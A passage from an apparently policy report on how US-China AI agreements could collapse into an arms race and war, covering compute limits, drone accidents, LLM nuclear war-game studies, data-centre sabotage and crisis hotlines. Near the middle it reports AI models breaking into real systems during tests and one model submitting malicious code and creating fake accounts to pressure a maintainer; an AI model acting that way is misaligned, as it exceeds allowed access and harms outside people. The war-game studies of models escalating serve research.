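Davidson tentatively suggested programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. Governments that have just agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations would find that hard to accept. A false alarm would also trigger an attack that nobody was in a position to stop.

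Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. A secret programme would then have less compute to use. In Gan's equations, too, the catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing and both countries' methods stayed the same. But algorithms leak to covert programmes more easily than chips do, and the resulting models might be harder to check. Davidson still prefers to start this way because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but destroying valuable data centres would be very difficult.

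A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed deal. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would then matter much more, since nobody else would have many.

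The objection to letting compute accumulate seems sound, whichever estimate of speed is right. Plan A also helps China catch up in chips and algorithms so that no single country controls the technology. Davidson worries that China could then win a restarted race. Gan's results suggest another problem, that two equal rivals have the least time to respond to a violation.

### Why armed forces move at a different pace

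Gan's model and Plan A both concern general-purpose AI, which needs enormous amounts of compute. Most military AI needs far less, so 100 times as much compute would hardly speed it up. The existing US-China pledges have not visibly slowed any military programme, so their collapse would probably change the pace little. The speed of a restart would become important if a future agreement actually slowed development, and it would then depend on data, testing and procurement at least as much as on chips.

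A target recognition system has to learn from examples of the targets it will meet. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian organisation had collected two million hours of drone video from the war, which engineers could use to train such systems. Neither the United States nor China has anything comparable for a naval war in the western Pacific. They can simulate such a war, but they can't be sure that the simulated ships, weather and jamming resemble the real thing. If an agreement banned a weapon but allowed both navies to go on recording each other's ships, the navy with the better recordings would have a head start when the agreement ended.

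Extra chips can't always shorten weapons testing. Engineers can run a million simulated attacks overnight, but they still have to put a drone in salt water to see what fails. Pentagon policy also normally requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before forces use it, though the department can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. A government in a hurry could skip much of this testing and review and field a less reliable weapon, which would restart the race sooner and make accidents more likely.

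Buying weapons in large numbers is slower still. The American defence budget usually takes about two years to go from planning to spending, and even the Replicator programme, which the Pentagon set up to move faster, fell far short of its target. Chinese factories make most of the world's small drones and many of the parts that American companies need. When Beijing imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. If an agreement limiting numbers collapsed, China could probably expand its drone fleet faster than the United States could.

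The terms of the agreement affect how fast a race restarts as much as the technology does. If the agreement only required people to approve each drone strike, either navy could restart the race with a software update. If it limited the number of drones instead, both navies would need months or years to build more, and each would have a reasonable chance of noticing the other's production.

Gan's condition is still useful here, with different delays. Suppose China needs three years to build and test a forbidden drone force in secret, and the United States needs one year to notice and three more to field an answer. The American answer would arrive a year after China's force was ready. If American engineers had already designed and tested an equivalent, the answer might take one year instead of three and arrive in time. Both governments therefore have good reason to keep such designs ready while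 an agreement holds. But a state would also need a tested weapon and an idle production line for its own breakout, and its rival could not reliably tell which purpose they served.

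## How renewed competition could lead to armed conflict

A renewed race over military AI could make war between the United States and China more likely, though not inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for four decades without going to war with each other. A poorly tested weapon could start a clash, or commanders could hand decisions to machines that escalate faster than people can follow. One country might sabotage the other's AI project and face retaliation. A country that expected to fall behind for good might attack while it still had a chance. None of this has happened between the United States and China, so the evidence comes from accidents, past crises, war games and theory.

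### Untested drones near Taiwan

If an agreement on naval drones collapsed and the American and Chinese navies rushed to deploy more of them, both might skip tests to keep up. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that competitors in a race cut corners on safety, as he thinks AI companies already do. With both navies' drones patrolling the same waters around Taiwan, one could mistake a close pass for an attack and fire. The other side's drones could fire back and hit a crewed ship. The two governments would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the first shot was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

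Even fairly reliable drones could cause such an accident if they met often enough. If American and Chinese drones meet 20 times a day, and one encounter in 10,000 ends in an unintended attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.9999^7,300, or about 52 percent. If hurried testing raises the failure rate to one in 2,000, the chance is 97 percent. Nobody knows the real rates, but mature weapons have attacked the wrong targets. The Patriot air defence system had been in service for nearly twenty years when largely automated American batteries shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

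The rules for encounters at sea don't work well for drones. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout, and others cover only crewed craft, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). The article describes a tabletop game in which experts played out a crisis set in the South China Sea around 2030. In the game, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both American and Chinese forces deployed large numbers of drones. The players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own drones even if China refused to.

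The crisis is most likely to stop while both sides have lost only machines. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, by his account, it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. When a Russian fighter forced an American drone down into the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested but did not retaliate.

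A conflict between autonomous weapons would probably change once people died. In a RAND war game, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in its region, and all sides had autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting escalated until people died. Yuna Wong, one of the designers, says "it was a different game after that" in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

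Governments can still avoid escalation after a death. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew until the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret, which ended the crisis. A software fault is harder to understand than a pilot's mistake, though, so China might not believe an American claim that a drone had fired by itself.

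*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) is the best experiment on this kind of accident. It divided 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or national security research into 48 teams. Each team advised the president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The experiment randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as accurate and its crew as well trained. Neither factor made a detectable difference to the recommendations.

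In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. China wanted to escalate in half the scenarios and to keep the status quo in the rest, and this difference did change what the teams recommended. The results suggest that officials may not become more cautious just because a weapon is less reliable, but that a restrained response from Beijing could still calm a crisis. Most players saw the crisis from an American point of view, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how Chinese officials would respond.

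### Decisions at machine speed

A government that expects its rival's weapons to react in seconds has a strong reason to let its own do the same. Burgess Laird describes the dangers in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary about the United States and Russia. If each side fears losing most of its forces in the opening minutes of a conflict, each has a reason to strike first. Once fighting begins, it could move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or find a way to end it. If one side paused its attacks to offer talks, the other side's software, programmed to exploit every opening, might attack harder.

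The fighting could then threaten nuclear forces. Laird imagines NATO drones destroying Russian air defences and command posts to expel an invading army. Some of the radars and command posts would also serve Russia's nuclear forces, so Moscow might think that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. China's conventional and nuclear forces also overlap. Its rocket force operates both kinds of missile, and its DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An American drone swarm hunting for conventional launchers could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and Chinese leaders would have little time to work out whether the attack was deliberate.

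A RAND war game gives some support to the claim about speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the report on the game by Wong and her colleagues, found that players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show how committed they were, and that the speed of those weapons then led to unintended escalation. Wong and her colleagues also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. They called the work exploratory, and a war game can show that such an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen.

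Armed forces could also automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. They think automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of these decisions. But software could still shape the warnings and options that reach a leader. It could make mistakes that a person would notice, or an enemy could trick it, and officials in a hurry might trust it too much.

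A person who has reason to doubt a machine's warning can stop an escalation. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Leaders can more easily doubt a warning when they believe their nuclear forces would survive an attack, because they can wait before responding. The United States can wait because it keeps most of its deployed warheads on submarines. China has far fewer warheads and submarines, so its leaders may feel more pressure to act quickly.

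### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to test what advice language models would give in a real one. In the early studies, the models often escalated. In a 2024 simulation summarised by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that violent actions were still less common than peaceful ones. It also cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

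Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan crisis as their human experts, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models couldn't imitate different kinds of people. Describing the players in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers hardly ever argued. All these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

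*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

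In 95 percent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without one, although the deadline games also had different scenarios. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

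A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from short lists of options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

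The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy, because several answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

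These two studies differ so much in design that they don't really contradict each other. Payne had models lead a country through a contest that one side would win, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single piece of advice. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goal of the game affects whether models escalate. In its games, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute repeatedly avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games affected the results.

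Other small changes have large effects on how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models became more aggressive when the instructions primed them for coercion, while an appeal to norms made them much less aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

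These simulations are weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do. Real leaders do make concessions, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, but no model made that kind of move in 21 of Payne's games. Games with human players are also biased, because people who come to play a war game tend to want something to happen. The simulations are more useful as tests of software that armed forces might buy. A program that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and talks on the next is unreliable whatever the right answer is, and an officer who asks it only once won't see the inconsistency.

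### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

A government could try to sabotage its rival's AI before it is ready, instead of trying to react as fast as the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens all others, because it could lose control of the AI and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project. Because data centres are easy to attack, the paper argues, any state that tries to build superintelligence should expect sabotage and so has little reason to try.

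Hendrycks and colleagues think that this already describes the position of the United States and China. Unlike Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, MAIM would not need a treaty. They describe a series of increasingly serious steps that a rival could take:

- It spies on the project's staff and computers.
- It secretly makes chips fail or training go wrong.
- It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
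- It bombs them.
- It attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if several conditions hold. Each state must be able to detect a rival's dangerous project and disable it in time, and the rival must be unable to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues think protection is impractical because a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and someone could still hack it or bribe its staff. Both governments must also know what actions the other is prepared to take, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They must be able to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, which is why the theory's proponents favour inspections. Both governments should also build large data centres far from cities.

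The biggest difficulty is deciding when to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a government would have to act on an estimate of what an unfinished AI system will be able to do. In the earlier example of a fairly good detector, half of all alarms were false. If an agreement had just broken down, the inspectors who could have checked whether an alarm was real would have left, but the rival would still know the location of every site they had visited.

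MAIM also needs rivals to know about sabotage that is meant to be secret. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert cyberattacks because training runs often fail anyway, so the victim may never suspect anything. But an attack doesn't warn a government that mistakes it for a software bug. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, points out that the defender can't deter covert sabotage by threatening to retaliate if it might not know whom to punish.

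Sabotage may not achieve much, either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI laboratory could recover faster if it had copies of its models and methods elsewhere. MAIM also has little bearing on most military AI, which doesn't depend on giant data centres.

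If the victim discovered the sabotage, it might disable one of the attacker's data centres in return. The attacker might then hit a power plant, people might die, and the two governments would be in a conflict that neither had planned. But this could easily stop at the first step. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and a government can keep quiet about an attack the public hasn't noticed much more easily than about a missile strike on a building in its own territory.

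A country could also appear to be under attack when nobody had ordered an attack. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

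In another test that July, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not make it attack less often.

Suppose that a Chinese company's model broke into an American AI laboratory during a test, a month after the two countries had accused each other of cheating. American investigators would find stolen passwords and malicious code on computers used to train a model. If the American government believed in MAIM, it would expect this kind of attack and might be quicker to see an accident as sabotage. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the same lack of concealment here would help investigators recognise an accident. But the investigators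 would probably need the Chinese company's records to be sure. The new incident channel might help if Beijing was willing to use it.

Data centres have already come under physical attack in wartime. On March 1, 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the two sites in the Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone had landed near the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attack caused structural damage and cut off power, and that the fire suppression systems added water damage. Banking and payment services suffered outages (Kahn, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* quotes the Uptime Institute, which certifies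 data centres, as calling it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This shows how easily a commercial data centre can become a military target when armed forces also use it. It is weaker evidence for MAIM, because the war had already begun and Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from training a model.

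Where the sites are may matter more. American companies plan to build some of their most advanced data centres in the Gulf, within reach of cheap drones. Brookings warns that even costly defences may not stop a sustained attack there. Beijing might consider a strike in the Gulf less dangerous than one on American soil, but Washington might not see much difference.

### Attacking before it is too late

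A government that thought sabotage had failed, or would only delay its rival, might consider a preventive war, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep that promise, as James Fearon explained in 1995. A covert AI programme makes this problem worse because its discovery can suddenly reveal a large shift in power and shows that the state that hid it breaks promises.

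A small model shows when such an attack might look worthwhile. Let S be the value a government puts on the present situation, L the value of living with a permanently dominant rival, and W the value of attacking now. Let q be the chance that the rival becomes dominant if nobody stops it. Attacking looks better than waiting if

W > (1 − q)S + qL

which is the same as

q > (S − W) / (S − L)

Suppose S is 100 and L is 20. An attack is worth 70 if it leads only to a conventional war and −1,000 if it leads to nuclear war. The table shows how likely the rival's dominance has to be before attacking looks better. In the last column, L is −200 because the government expects that a dominant rival could destroy its nuclear forces and dictate terms to it.

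| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | Required q if L = 20 | Required q if L = −200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 10% |
| 1% | 51% | 14% |
| 3% | 78% | 21% |
| 5% | Attacking is never better | 28% |

A 5 percent risk of nuclear war deters the government in the middle column, however sure it is that it will fall behind, but does not deter one that expects to be at its rival's mercy. The numbers are invented, and the model overstates the case for attacking because it assumes that an attack always stops the rival. But the model does show why beliefs about what AI could do to nuclear forces are so important. Hendrycks and colleagues mention AI that could find submarines in the open ocean, locate mobile missile launchers or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Mueller argues that a government may attack because it fears such a system, even if the system would never work.

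AI also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes, and that one side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues also argue that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, a US announcement that it will win the race could create the fear Washington wants to avoid.

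Fear of decline has contributed to past wars. In 1914 German generals believed that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat. In 1941 Japan was running out of oil under an American embargo, and the warships that Congress had approved in 1940 would soon make the American navy much stronger than Japan's. Both Germany and Japan also had other reasons to fight.

China has twice been a possible target of preventive attack. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but he wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. Neither superpower attacked, even though China had no bomb in 1963 and only a small arsenal in 1969. Today China could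 retaliate by destroying American cities, so an American president would have far more reason to hold back than Kennedy did.

A preventive war, unlike a clash between drones, would also require a decision by a national leader. A president would have to believe that the rival was about to gain a lasting lead, that war would prevent this, and that nothing else would. Advisers could challenge each of these beliefs, and a government that doubted any of them could spend its money on catching up instead.

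### Why a race might stay below the level of war

The strongest reason to expect peace is that nuclear weapons would still deter attack. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a safe first strike possible. A defender can use decoys, move its missiles at random, keep its command systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would have to defeat all of this at once, on the first attempt, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. For the same reason, it couldn't count on a perfect missile defence. So even a country with a huge lead in AI and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

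This argument is convincing about what AI could do to a well-prepared nuclear power, but it depends on leaders understanding it and on China's smaller arsenal being prepared well enough.

Uncertainty about AI's military value could also encourage caution. A general would be taking a great risk by starting a war on the advice of a battle-planning model they had never seen used in one. But the same uncertainty lets optimists on both sides believe that their own systems are better. Leaders are more likely to be cautious if they think about what happens when the software fails, which is one reason realistic testing matters.

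Better information could make leaders less afraid, as it did when satellite photographs ended the "missile gap" scare around 1961. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, similarly argues that the greatest danger with AI is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's AI is. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and very advanced AI might then help governments predict each other's behaviour. Brundage thinks a faster race would be more dangerous, because speed makes companies and governments careless. Kreps may be right about uncertainty, but two governments that had just accused each other of cheating would be unlikely to race openly.

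Most predictions that AI will cause war lack direct evidence, and predictions that it will keep the peace are no better supported. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists several of the predictions of war, including "flash wars" and defence planners relying on brittle AI recommendations.

Nuclear deterrence seems to limit wars better than it prevents clashes. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with missiles and large numbers of drones. People died on both sides, but the two governments agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

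## What can interrupt the cycle

India and Pakistan stopped fighting in May 2025 after a Pakistani general phoned an Indian counterpart on a hotline that their armies had used for decades, though Washington also claimed credit. A phone call can give governments time to find out whether a state has cheated on an agreement, though it can't settle the question. Governments have also tried private commissions, responses agreed in advance and unilateral restraint. Each of these has worked at least once, usually when both sides already wanted to avoid a race.

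### The crisis channels of 2026

EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the AI incident channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Beijing could use it, for example, to explain an accidental break-in by a Chinese model before American officials decided it was an attack.

By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should follow one. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared answers, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. If trade officials staffed the channel, a warning might take hours to reach the generals deciding how to respond. A low threshold for alerts could produce so many that officials missed an important one, while a high threshold could make the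 first alert itself a cause for alarm.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to set up an "AI red phone" and to define "genuine security threat", narrowly at first. The phrase came from Chinese state television, which wanted to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. A covert battle-planning model could count as either, so the red phone might not cover the violations that matter most here.

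The military memorandum on crisis communication would cover the armed forces directly. On November 2 and 3, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military in Washington to discuss adding channels and communicating faster, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was the working group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The memorandum was still unfinished in mid-November. Tserkovny (2026), in *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing it.

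Officers from both countries already use an older maritime forum to review how they have carried out their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes a session held in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, which covered the past year. They could add rules for drones to that review without setting up a new forum.

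### When Beijing did not answer

The two countries signed the maritime agreement in 1998 to prevent collisions. The South China Morning Post notes that the spy plane collision off Hainan three years later showed the agreement's limits. American officials spent much of the first day trying to reach someone in Beijing with authority to discuss the collision. Diplomats settled the crisis after 11 days, but the maritime forum did not discuss the collision until that September.

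In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling the maritime meetings, the annual defence policy talks and planned talks between regional commanders. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore these contacts, and the maritime meetings resumed the following April. Those meetings, which are meant to prevent accidents, had been suspended for about 20 months because of Taiwan, the issue most likely to lead to a war.

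On February 4, 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two defense ministries had agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008, so equipment was not the obstacle. The two countries' defense chiefs did not speak again until April 2024.

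Chinese officials have tended to treat contact as a reward for good behavior, much as Xiao describes trust as a condition for cooperation. Some Chinese analysts also think safety rules would mainly make American patrols near China's coast more comfortable. If Beijing still sees crisis talks this way, it could close the channels just as a compliance dispute began.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, has a better record. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages on it. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship by mistake, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft had taken off from a nearby carrier. Both governments wanted to stay out of the war, and Soviet leaders could check Johnson's explanation against reports from their own ships.

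Relations between the American and Chinese armed forces have improved since then. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said in November 2025 that he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", according to The Watch. In July 2026, at a party at the Chinese embassy for the Chinese army's anniversary, a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, called communication "stronger than it has been in years", Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. No serious crisis has yet tested the improved contacts.

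Defence ties also depend on who is in office. In August, claims that Hegseth was about to lose his job were enough to raise doubts about them (The Star's *Claims Hegseth ‘on verge of losing job’ raise questions* (2026)). The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) advises taking small steps in less sensitive areas, because "big, flashy deals" could leave relations more precarious under the next administration. Regular meetings between officials who know each other may last longer than an understanding between two presidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

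A crisis channel is easy to set up because it needs no inspections, but that also makes it easy to abuse. A state that was cheating could report a deliberate break-in as an accident, or delay its answer while its engineers moved the evidence. Either side could also use the talks to gather intelligence. In remarks that Chinese officials can also read, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended AI talks partly because Washington would otherwise lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

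### A private commission for compliance disputes

A crisis channel is for events that leaders have to deal with in hours, but a suspicion of cheating may take months to investigate. The United States and the Soviet Union created a separate body for this in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first limits on offensive missiles. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with diplomats, military officers and technical experts on each side, and kept its proceedings secret unless both sides agreed to publish them.

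The commission settled one dispute over the use of a radar. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. The treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment in this role, since that could secretly turn thousands of anti-aircraft missiles into a national missile defence. The Americans raised the matter in the commission in early 1975. Soviet officials denied any violation and said the treaty allowed radars to help with safety and measurement at test ranges. The activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a more precise definition of a forbidden test.

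Moscow never had to admit wrongdoing, and Washington could keep the public from learning how it had watched the tests. The treaty also became clearer. Critics suspected that the Soviet Union had stopped the tests only because its engineers had already learned what they needed. Nobody outside the Soviet government could rule that out, but the Soviet Union never built such a defence around the SA-5.

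The commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States raised there in 1983. More discussion could hardly help, because the two sides already agreed on what had been built and where, and Soviet leaders were unwilling to give up the radar. The Reagan administration also distrusted the commission and began publishing its accusations in January 1984. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission "an Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns. Foreign ministers resolved the dispute in 1989.

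A private commission therefore seems to work best when a violation is ambiguous or when the accused government is willing to stop. It can't replace verification, because the American complaints relied on evidence from satellites and other monitoring tools. It can outlast leaders, since this one met under American presidents from Nixon to Clinton. A cheating state can exploit it by answering slowly, so a US-China version would need deadlines and a rule for what happens when a government misses one.

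A commission on the Shenzhen understanding would also need an agreed record to interpret. The American and Soviet commissioners had a treaty text that both governments had signed, but this commission would first have to agree on what Trump and Xi had said, and then on what it means for a human to be "involved". Reaching that agreement might itself prevent some disputes.

### Responses agreed in advance

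If a private answer doesn't resolve the suspicion, a government may find that it has nothing between another protest and withdrawal. Negotiators can fill that gap by agreeing on smaller responses before anyone is angry, as the naval powers did with their escalator clause in 1936. For an agreement on AI chips and training, the steps might look like this:

| What one side finds | What the agreement lets it do | When the response ends |
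|---|---|---|
| An unexplained power reading | Ask privately, with an answer due in two weeks | After a convincing answer |
| No answer, or a poor one | Carry out extra inspections of the site | After three clean visits |
| The other side turns inspectors away | Stop sharing data on one of its own sites | When inspectors get in |
| Undeclared chips | Exceed its own chip limit by the same number | When the other side registers or destroys them |
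| A second proven violation within three years | Suspend one limit for six months | Automatically, unless it renews the suspension |

The parties to the Iran nuclear deal resolved small violations without ending the deal, but they had too few intermediate penalties for serious ones. Twice in 2016, inspectors found that Iran had slightly more than its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran shipped the excess abroad and the deal continued. For serious violations, the main penalty was "snapback", which restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once. Britain, France and Germany held off using it for years while Iran exceeded one limit after another. They triggered it in August 2025, when little of the deal was left.

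Inspectors could weigh the heavy water, and everyone could see when the excess was gone, but software can't be measured that way. Suppose American intelligence learned that a Chinese unit had loaded forbidden software that lets drones attack without a person's approval. The unit might have 12 drones, but the Chinese navy could copy the same file to 12,000 in a day. American officials would not know whether to respond to 12 drones or 12,000. If the US Navy responded by letting 12 of its own drones attack without approval, Beijing could not confirm that it had stopped at 12. Neither side could prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy.

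Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by tying responses to things inspectors can count, such as refused visits, undeclared chips or unexplained hours of computing. The response would then be proportional to the obstruction rather than to the military value of the violation. But a country could use a small cluster to train a dangerous weapon and still receive only a small penalty.

Graduated responses need more verification than a hotline or a commission does, because each step requires a finding that a violation occurred. A new leader would inherit them as part of the agreement but could still withdraw from it. A cheating state could study the steps and keep its violations just below the threshold for the next one, or decide that a useful violation is worth the mildest penalty. Harsher penalties for repeated violations would make this less attractive.

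### Restraint without a treaty

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two rivals to slow an arms race without negotiating first. One state announces a small, visible act of restraint as part of a longer plan. It invites the other to respond, then carries out the act on schedule without bargaining over it. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side answers with restraint, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first state responds firmly, but only enough to undo the gain. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

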